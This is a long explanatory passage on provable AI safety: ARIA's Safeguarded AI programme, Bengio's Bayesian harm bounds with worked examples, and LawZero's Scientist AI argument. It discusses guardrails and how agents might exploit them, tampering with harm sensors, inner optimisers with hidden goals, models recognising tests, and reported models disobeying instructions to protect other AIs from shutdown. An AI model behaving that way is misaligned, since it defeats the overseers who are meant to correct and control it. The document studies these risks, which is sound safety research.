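AI has improved quickly at this work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. Writing verified software is a different test, because the AI has to produce both the program and the proof. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 specifications in three programming languages. Given only the specification, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus/Rust and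 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny automates part of the proof, which may explain some of the difference.

These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over much of the search. They don't show that AI can decide what needs proving, because each task came with its specification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof checker gives AI systems training feedback that is hard to cheat, since a proof must cover every case, not just the tested ones. But a system can still exploit a bad specification. If the specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

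### ARIA's programme

ARIA has backed these ideas with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

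ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. One studies supermartingale certificates, which are formulas whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. The robot's two formulas are of this kind. ARIA also funded six teams to study social and legal questions, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams working on applications. A further funding call offered £14.2 million for software tools.

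By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme and turned to expanding the tools. Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of work on physical applications. In spring 2026 Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

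The programme now concentrates on using AI to verify software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. The cycle includes attacks because a proof can't rule out dangers that the specification or its assumptions omit.

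As of December 2026, the most concrete results on ARIA's page came from a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team had interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply process and identified promising uses, but was still building and testing the AI with industrial partners. The page reported no AI system in use with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues defined. Dalrymple had become pessimistic about the timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted him as saying that the science needed before people can assume that advanced systems are reliable was "just not likely to materialise in time".

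### Where the world model comes from

Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require any particular source for the world model. Engineers can write it by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, or a language model can write it as a program that people inspect. The most ambitious option is to derive it from the laws of physics. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a human, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to cover each one.

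They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But carrying out one plan requires accurate predictions only about that plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every relevant way things could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification for AI safety, doubts that such proofs can cover that much of the physical world, and Omohundro has replied to him.

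The Bayesian approach uses a distribution over theories, learned from data, as its world model. Suppose the data leave two theories about the robot's floor, p = 0.01 with posterior probability 0.9 and p = 0.05 with posterior probability 0.1. A certificate like the one above shows that the probability of reaching the stairs within ten steps is at most 10p², which is 0.001 under the first theory and 0.025 under the second. The posterior-weighted average of these bounds is 0.0034, so the robot passes. If the engineers instead required safety for every p up to 0.05, the robot would fail, because the true probability at p = 0.05 is about 0.021.

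The Bayesian verdict therefore depends on both the posterior and the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a large network trained to approximate the posterior will get closer to it with more training.

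## The Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

The robot passed its safety check because the engineers averaged over two theories of the floor, but it would have failed under one of them. A stricter guarantee would have to hold whichever theory is true. Bengio and several co-authors have proved bounds of this kind, and the case for trusting Bayesian systems more than ordinary networks depends largely on these bounds.

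### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Tests can't cover every context in which people will use a capable system.
2. A network's good performance in tested contexts gives no reason to trust it in untested ones.
3. A posterior over theories supports a bound on the risk of a particular action, even in an untested context.

In August 2024, Bengio argued in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the law should require tests, but that they are only "spot checks". Because tests can miss failures and a system may recognise that it is being tested, he would also assess each action when the system proposes it. The guardrail has to establish only that the action carries an acceptable risk in its context, not that the system is safe in general.

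The second premise comes from how training works. As Bengio explained earlier that year in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, training tends to settle on one account of the data when many others fit equally well. Even unlimited data may not show which account is right. Suppose medical records show that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may prolong life, or people who look after their health may be more likely to take it. Both theories can fit any number of such records, but they predict different results if doctors give the vitamin to everybody. A network that has implicitly learned one of these theories may confidently predict the wrong result.

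*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, reports that Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who used an unusual but legal style.

Taken literally, though, the second premise is too strong, because a random sample does give information about untested cases. The premise is convincing for contexts that differ from the tests or that an opponent has chosen.

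### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

Russell (2024), in *AI*, a conference talk, argues that if people are to keep control of machines more capable than themselves, "the only option is AI systems that are provably beneficial". He calls it hopeless to start with an opaque system and then try to make it safe. But he doesn't reserve trust for Bayesian systems, since his list of promising designs includes programs that can only take logically valid steps.

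Bengio's conclusion is weaker. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that nobody, including him, has any guarantee that current approaches will fail. He wants an alternative because "even a 1% chance" of something going terribly wrong is unacceptable to him. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) write in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that systems designed to be safe "could represent a stronger form of protection" than tests. A forum post about their work, with the same title, describes the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" and contrasts it with a formal proof of safety.

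The premises support only the weaker conclusion, because they don't rule out other sources of evidence, such as the proofs about the aircraft networks.

### Russell's probabilistic programs

Russell wants to replace opaque networks with what he calls well-founded AI. In a set of slides, Russell (2023) judged that black-box AI is "unlikely to support the level of assurance" people need. A well-founded system consists of parts with a precise logical or probabilistic meaning, so engineers can derive the whole system's behaviour from its parts and how they fit together.

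He prefers to build with probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs that make some of their choices at random. The engineer's two theories about bad advisories can be written as a program of a few lines. It picks a failure rate of 1 per cent with probability 0.9, or 10 per cent with probability 0.1, and then produces bad advisories at that rate. Running the program generates imaginary data, while an inference algorithm works backwards from real data. Given that the first advisory was bad, the algorithm returns the posteriors of 0.47 and 0.53. Anybody who reads the program can see that it ignores fog and can add a line to account for it.

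According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Russell, his central hypothesis is that general-purpose AI must know things and reason with that knowledge. His example, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, is the LIGO gravitational-wave detector, whose inventors needed to know physics and couldn't have learned it by looking at billions of earlier detectors.

Russell also tells a story about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. He means that AI companies can't give strong assurances because of the technology they chose, so the companies are responsible for the difficulty, not the regulator. The story makes the choice look easier than it is, because aeroplanes exist and a well-founded general-purpose AI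 does not. Russell told the Senate that most approaches to safety by design were less developed than the methods companies use to correct a model after training, which he considered very leaky.

Bengio shares Russell's interest in explicit theories but would still use a large neural network to estimate their probabilities. Using a neural network makes his proposal easier to combine with current technology but leaves a black box inside the system.

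### The cautious proposal of 2024

In the February 2024 proposal, a hypothesis can be any computer program that might explain the data. Shorter programs get a higher prior probability, for instance one proportional to 2^(−L) for a program L bits long. Under that prior, a program ten bits longer than another starts about a thousand times less probable, but ten observations that are each twice as likely under the longer program would make the two equally probable.

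Bengio then argues that an AI that rejects every action that some plausible theory predicts will cause major harm will avoid the major harms the correct theory predicts, provided the correct theory is among those the data leave plausible. To apply the rule, the AI looks for a theory whose posterior probability, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds a threshold. If it finds one, it rejects the action.

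People would describe the relevant harms in ordinary language, perhaps starting from a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Bengio prefers this to labeling thousands of examples, because a system could fit the examples without learning what people meant by harm. The AI would treat each plausible reading of the description as a further hypothesis, and a reading under which the action is harmful could be enough to block it.

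A network that estimates the posterior may wrongly treat a far-fetched theory as plausible, which mostly makes the AI too careful. Overlooking a plausible theory that predicts harm is much more dangerous. Bengio hopes to limit this by having the AI consider all the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have missed too.

### One correct member of a committee

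Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may overrule the one who is right. Following the most worried member is always safe, but a member with a very implausible theory could then block every action.

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a reactor. Three theories of the reaction had equal priors, and the data have since favoured theory A:

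| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The products add up to 0.0117, so the average probability of harm is about 0.012. That is the right number for someone who accepts the posterior and cares about the expected number of accidents. But if C is true, the real risk is 77 times as high. A bound that holds under every theory would be 0.9. Using a lower bound in the guardrail requires a justification for ignoring C.

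### When the data are independent

In the simplest case, the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each observation is a separate draw from the same fixed distribution. If the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, no two make identical predictions, and the true one has a prior above zero, then a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob implies that the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. After some number N of observations, the true theory always has the highest posterior.

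Let p be a theory's posterior and h the probability of harm it predicts. Call the true theory T, and let K be the cautious theory, the one with the largest product p·h. After N observations,

p(T)·h(K) ≥ p(K)·h(K) ≥ p(T)·h(T).

The left inequality holds because T has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because K has the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Dividing by p(T) gives h(K) ≥ h(T), so the probability of harm under the cautious theory is never lower than the true probability. Bengio and colleagues state this as Proposition 3.3. In the reactor example, K is theory C and the bound is 0.9.

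The theorem's practical weakness is that nobody knows N. After N observations, one wouldn't need the cautious theory, because the most probable theory would be the true one and would give the exact risk. The cautious theory helps earlier, because the same inequalities show that h(K) is a valid bound as soon as the true theory is at least as probable as the cautious one, even if other theories are still more probable.

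How long this takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If the network in the engineer's example really gives bad advisories 1 per cent of the time, each encounter multiplies the odds in favour of that theory by a geometric average of about 1.07, so a hundred encounters typically multiply them by more than a thousand. Theories that disagree only about rare events take far longer to tell apart.

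### When the data depend on earlier actions

An agent's data are rarely i.i.d., because its actions influence what it sees. An agent that never heats a reactor may never learn which theory of the hot reactor is right, so its posterior may stay split between theories forever. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on the weaker fact that the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely to fall very far.

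Let W be 1 divided by the current posterior of the true theory, so that W rises when the truth loses ground. For a possible next observation z, let P_true(z) be its probability under the true theory and P_mix(z) its average probability under all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by P_true(z)/P_mix(z), so

W_new = W · P_mix(z) / P_true(z).

The observations really occur with probabilities P_true(z). The expected value of W_new is therefore

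Σ P_true(z) · W · P_mix(z)/P_true(z) = W · Σ P_mix(z) ≤ W,

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. P_true cancels, and the probabilities P_mix(z) can't add up to more than 1. W is therefore a supermartingale: like the formulas in the robot's certificate, it never rises on average.

We can check this with the engineer's numbers. Suppose the 10 per cent theory, with its prior of 0.1, is true. W starts at 10, then falls to 1.9 after a bad advisory or rises to 10.9 after a good one. The average is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 10.9 = 10.

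W can still rise a long way by bad luck, but Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability of this. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that never goes up on average. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it if it reached that value, and make a profit on average, which is impossible. In general, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives (Proposition 4.2).

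This limit can hardly be improved. Suppose a rival theory gives the first observation a probability of 100 per cent, the true theory gives it 5 per cent, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If both theories start with a probability of 50 per cent and that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior probability drops to just under 5 per cent and stays there.

### From the posterior to a bound on harm

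The first bound follows in one step. The true risk h(T) equals p(T)·h(T) divided by p(T). The numerator can't exceed the largest product p·h among all the theories, and with probability at least 1 − δ, p(T) is at least δ times the prior of T. So

h(T) ≤ (largest p·h) / (δ × prior of T).

This is Proposition 4.3. In the reactor example, the largest product is 0.009 and every prior is 1/3. The bound is 0.18 for δ = 0.15, but 1.8 for δ = 0.015, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

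Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by making a shortlist. They rank the theories by posterior and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory goes on the list if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. That combined posterior is never more than 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is on the list. Now let

α < δ × prior of T.

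With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth is always above α, so the truth stays on the list (Proposition 4.4). The highest probability of harm on the list is then at least as high as the true probability of harm (Proposition 4.5).

For the reactor, α = 0.05 puts A and B on the shortlist and leaves out C, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is then 0.02. Since δ must be greater than 0.05 ÷ (1/3) = 0.15, the guarantee has a confidence just below 85 per cent. With α = 0.005, C is also on the shortlist and the bound rises to 0.9, at a confidence of up to about 98.5 per cent. The bound jumps at 97 per cent confidence, because C stays off the shortlist as long as α is above 0.01. A guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would therefore allow the heating at 96 per cent confidence and forbid it at 98 per cent.

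These percentages describe how reliable the method is before any data arrive. They hold whichever of the three theories is true, and simultaneously for all times and all proposed actions. By contrast, the posterior probability that A or B is true, given these data and equal priors, is 99 per cent.

Choosing α requires knowing how small the prior of the true theory might be. With three equal priors this is easy. With a prior over all programs, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe could have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. Almost every action looks dangerous under some theory that improbable. If the true theory isn't among those considered, its prior is zero and the proofs give no guarantee.

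The shortlist can unexpectedly help against an agent that learns to interfere with the sensors or people that report harm. One theory might define harm as what really happens, and another as what the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, both theories predict the same data, so no evidence can separate them. For a small enough α, both will very probably be on the shortlist. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A guardrail that uses an average over theories might not, if that theory has a low posterior.

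### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrails in a game small enough for them to compute the posterior exactly. The game is a bandit, named after the slot machine, with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are either on or off, and a hidden list specifies which features score points. Pulling an arm yields one point for each scoring feature that is on, plus random noise. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start. The agent updates the lists' probabilities after every pull and favours arms with a high expected reward.

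If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so an arm that good explodes half the time. This puts safety in direct conflict with what the agent wants. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. Each guardrail blocks an arm if its estimate of the risk exceeds a limit. The results come from 10,000 episodes:

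| Estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| True probability of an explosion, which a real guardrail couldn't know | almost no deaths at low limits; many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | no deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than with the true probability |
| Highest probability on the shortlist | α near 0: few deaths, little reward; α near 1: many deaths, and more reward up to a point |
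| Probability under the cautious theory from the i.i.d. result | few deaths, little reward |

A limit of 0.1 isn't safe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk lead to an explosion 93 per cent of the time. A guardrail that judges actions one at a time needs a limit that accounts for the number of actions.

With medium values of α, the shortlist did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game therefore provides no evidence that the bounds lead to better decisions than averaging does. The bounds do add a guarantee, but in this game it applies only when α is below about 0.001, because each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024.

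Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes without a guardrail and measured how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

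### What remains open

Bengio and colleagues list six problems that stand between these results and a working guardrail:

- keeping the guardrail from greatly overestimating harm;
- estimating the posterior at an affordable cost;
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action;
- working with partial explanations, because a complete theory of the relevant world is too large to handle;
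- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability;
- correcting for the errors of the network that makes the estimates, especially if the agent learns to exploit them.

Taking a maximum directly causes excessive caution. More data may not fix this, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses the uncertainty in a very broad Bayesian prior to recognise when pursuing its goal is risky, and then hands control to a trusted mentor. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well per step as the best mentor. It also provably doesn't cause any given event that is simple enough to describe until a mentor has caused it. The paper leaves finding a version that a computer can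 run to future work.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from LawZero, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if answering raises them too much. A harm that is equally likely either way no longer counts against the answer. Because the odds come from the posterior, these guarantees cover the risk as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would judge it from the data, whereas the earlier ones covered the risk under the unknown true theory.

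## The Scientist AI safety argument

The bounds on harm assume the posterior is known. In practice a large neural network would have to estimate it, with some error. If training had given the network goals of its own, it might underestimate exactly those risks that would lead a guardrail to stop it.

LawZero, the Montréal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, argues that the right kind of training makes this extremely unlikely. It calls its design the Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who only wants to understand the data. Bengio and 15 co-authors give the full argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released on 2 July 2026 and revised on 14 July. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), limits the claim to hidden goals that arise inside the network. The claim does not cover deliberate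 misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the network.

Bengio thinks today's models get hidden goals from learning to imitate people and then from learning to please them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning rewards and suspects the models learned it from human writing, since people protect their own kind.

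### From raw text to a guarded answer

Suppose a blogger wrote in May 2025 that a certain supplement prevents migraine. LawZero's dataset would record only that the blogger made this claim on that date, which is true whether or not the supplement works. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements go in as facts. Even a published scientific theory counts as a claim.

In their non-technical overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with texts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim. The rewritten texts would instead mainly teach a model about the people who make the claim.

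The Predictor is a neural network that starts with random weights. It takes a statement and a context and returns a probability, and its training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. Nearly all the training data are claims, but users want to ask about facts. LawZero adds a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. For the blogger's post, it must include "the supplement prevents migraine", and it may add others, such as "the blogger sells the supplement". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to explain the records better. LawZero assumes that facts about the world will usually make the best explanations, because one fact can account for what many people say. It acknowledges that this assumption needs testing.

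The Explainer also helps with answering questions. Suppose somebody asks whether a large trial of the supplement will find a benefit. The Predictor can answer directly, or the Explainer can first propose the statement that the supplement works. If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.1, and gives the trial a 0.8 chance of finding a benefit if the supplement works and 0.05 if it doesn't, the answer is

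0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

A direct answer of 0.4 would be inconsistent with this, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, applies the guardrail described earlier. The scaffold compares the Predictor's estimates of the probability p of a harmful event H with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α.

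With α = 0.1, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.002, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It releases an answer that adds the same 0.001 by raising the probability from 0.500 to 0.501, because the log-odds rise by only 0.004. The rule is also cautious only if withholding an answer is safer than giving it, which may be false in a medical emergency.

### Training that ignores consequences

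LawZero's central requirement is that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice between versions may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out rewarding a model for answers that users like, or choosing between versions by customer satisfaction. It also rules out keeping whichever version makes the fewest errors after release, since a system could reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict.

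Training may still include questions about the future, such as what would happen if the system published a certain answer. If developers later observe the outcome, they can add it to the dataset for the next model but may not use it to adjust the current one.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses shuffles, which exchange possible futures but leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. The exact posterior passes a similar test, because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the data, and a shuffle changes neither. In the argument, the trained Predictor doesn't have to pass this test, since ordinary errors are rarely symmetrical.

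*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates the definition with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on the number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the Predictor announces the probability of a step to the right. If the announced probability is between ¼ and ¾, the marker moves right with that probability. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, but the rest of the example requires this rule.) Every announcement in that range turns out to be correct, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, and the announcements can steer the marker.

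The relevant shuffle swaps left and right. An invariant Predictor must therefore give a step to the right at position z the same probability as a step to the left at position −z. This rules out some ways of steering and permits others:

| Announced probability of a step to the right | Effect | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ everywhere below +5, ¼ everywhere above it | draws the marker to +5 from both sides | no: at −3 it would have to be ¼, because it is ¾ at +3 |
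| ¾ below 0, ¼ above 0, ½ at 0 | keeps the marker near its starting point | yes |
| towards +5 when the marker is right of 0, towards −5 when it is left of 0, ½ at 0 and ±5 | draws the marker to one of two points, each equally likely | yes |

The paper points out the second case. The third also follows from the paper's rule, and it means an invariant Predictor could reliably bring about the event "the marker ends up about five steps from where it started".

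More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the example, the marker moves around a ring from a starting position drawn at random after deployment. This makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant Predictor has to make the same announcement everywhere and can't steer towards any particular position.

The protection the definition gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether ordinary language can describe them. The paper calls this a critical caveat but doesn't analyse it. For example, an AI's escape from human control has no obvious mirror image. A shuffle can't swap it with its opposite, because the two have different probabilities. The definition is also hard to test from a system's behaviour, and the paper leaves open exactly how it relates to the informal rule that training must contain no signal about consequences.

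### The theorem

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. This limit applies to the whole deployment, while α applies to a single answer. The definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior.

Now sort all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in one band have nearly the same loss. The theorem uses two numbers:

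- **R_shell**: for each band, take the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks in that band. R_shell is the largest of these shares.
- **C_bad**: a limit on how much training can increase these shares. At every step of training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad times its share at initialisation.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

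To prove it, let w_B be the probability that the network is in band B at that step, and d_B the probability that it is dangerous if it is in B. By the two definitions, d_B is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. So

P(dangerous) = Σ w_B · d_B ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ w_B = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities w_B add up to 1.

If one random network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band (R_shell = 10⁻⁹) and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand (C_bad = 10³), the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁶. If training can multiply the share by as much as a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

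Sorting networks by loss makes the assumption about C_bad more plausible. Training turns a random network, which predicts almost nothing correctly, into an accurate one, so it favours some networks enormously. That improvement doesn't count towards C_bad, which measures only whether, among networks equally close to the posterior, training reaches dangerous ones more often than a random draw would.

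The authors acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra alone once one assumes a limit on C_bad. Because a share can't exceed 1, some finite C_bad always exists if there are finitely many bands and training never reaches networks that were impossible at the start. The theorem is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. The authors expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, which the proof doesn't use.

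### Whether the two numbers are small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning at Go with random moves. If only one move in 100 is good enough, and a game takes 100 such moves, the probability of winning is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Before the chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

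The paper presents this figure as an illustration and notes that its theorem doesn't assume independence. Whether the errors are independent makes an enormous difference, because one network makes all 10,000 judgements. If one network in a hundred had a blind spot for slow manipulation, that flaw could cause all the errors, and the share of dangerous networks would be 10⁻² instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats the Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter for the harm. If the direction is random, on average 1 per cent of the squared error falls in those 100 dimensions. The appendix's formula puts the probability of at least 5 per cent falling there below 10⁻⁸⁹. But real errors needn't point in random directions. According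 to the appendix, the estimate can collapse if harmful errors hardly affect the loss. This could happen if the Predictor has a blind spot that few training questions touch. The argument therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

Go also shows why C_bad matters. Go programs find winning sequences that random play would never find, because their training rewards winning. Consequence-invariant training does not reward a network for causing H. It could still favour dangerous networks by accident if they tended to share another property that training favours, such as a flatter loss around them. The authors expect any such effect to be modest and propose checking whether properties of this kind predict stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adding noise during training would help secure the guarantees, but the July paper still lists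 the effect of noise on C_bad as a question for future work.

Nobody can compute either number in practice. Researchers could train many networks from different random starts and look for dangerous ones in each band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little. By the same calculation as for the simulated aircraft encounters, researchers would need about 3 billion random draws with no dangerous network to be 95 per cent confident that the share of dangerous networks in a band is below 10⁻⁹. Simple random draws won't reach the bands that matter most, because a randomly initialised network is almost never accurate. The paper concludes that certifying that R_shell is small would require arguments about the structure of the networks or much better sampling methods.

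The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so a system that uses it becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. The result doesn't rule out dangerous Predictors at earlier stages of training.

Either way, the exact posterior must itself be safe over the whole deployment when used with the guardrail. As in the exploding-bandit game, a limit on each step isn't enough. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by just under 0.01, and the effects added up, the total increase would be nearly 10, multiplying the odds of harm by about 22,000. The paper leaves whoever deploys the system to decide how to divide the permitted risk among answers.

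### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Training might produce what AI safety researchers call an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues its own goal and gives accurate answers as long as accuracy serves that goal. According to the Scientist AI safety argument, the Predictor's answers at zero loss exactly match those of the posterior, so they cannot be deceptive. Above zero loss, an inner optimiser would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and such patterns are rare in every band. The Predictor also has no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

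This reply depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad being small. Coordination is easiest with an inner optimiser, because one goal, stored once, could generate all 10,000 errors. Random networks are very unlikely to contain one. But the Predictor must learn to predict people who scheme, so training may well build some of the parts that an inner optimiser would need.

The first version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The revised version makes the weaker claim that the Predictor "is given no stake", which describes what the developers put in and leaves open whether training might give it one by accident.

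A related worry is that a network's internal states may contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The authors' reply relies on the Explainer, which produces statements in ordinary language. The Predictor evaluates each statement, and the results feed into the final answer, so a false explanation should make the answers less accurate. The authors admit that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold information that it can't put into words. They argue that such information would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors about harm, so their argument again depends on the theorem.

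Bengio distinguishes between withholding information and lying. He argues that, given enough data and computing power, the system may answer "unknown" to a question it could have settled, but its confident answers will be right. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the meaning of the unobserved statements. What "the supplement prevents migraine" means inside the network could drift away from what people mean by it. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out completely, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of such statements with an ordinary language model's.

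### Forecasts that change events

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.05 if the published forecast is below 0.3, and 0.9 if it is higher, because a high forecast frightens customers. Both 0.05 and 0.9 are then correct forecasts. A system that learned from the accuracy of its published forecasts might learn to pick whichever forecast made the world more predictable.

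LawZero trains the Predictor only on hypothetical questions about how probable a run would be if the system published the forecast q. The actual outcome never feeds back into the current Predictor. At deployment, the scaffold looks for a value of q that equals the Predictor's answer to that question. If it finds several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that this choice could ignore consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that is least committal about the future. The July paper also lets the scaffold choose the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which here is 0.05. That choice is sensible, but it steers events, so whoever writes the rule is responsible for the result.

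Sometimes no forecast is consistent. If a low forecast makes the bank careless and a high one prompts a rescue, every published number may turn out wrong, and the scaffold must choose the least inconsistent one. The method also depends on correct answers about forecasts that the system never publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that how to ensure those answers are correct is an open problem.

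### Agents built on the Predictor

A few lines of code can turn a Predictor into an agent. The code lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the most likely one. Fornasiere and colleagues analyse agency in terms of the actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. The Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have few actions open to it and little preference between outcomes. The surrounding code can add both actions and preferences.

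The July paper replies that the goals would then be in code that people can read, not hidden in the network's weights. This makes the goals easier to inspect, but it doesn't make the agent safe, and the theorem doesn't cover the agent. An agent that picks the best of thousands of actions will tend to pick those whose risks the Predictor underestimates.

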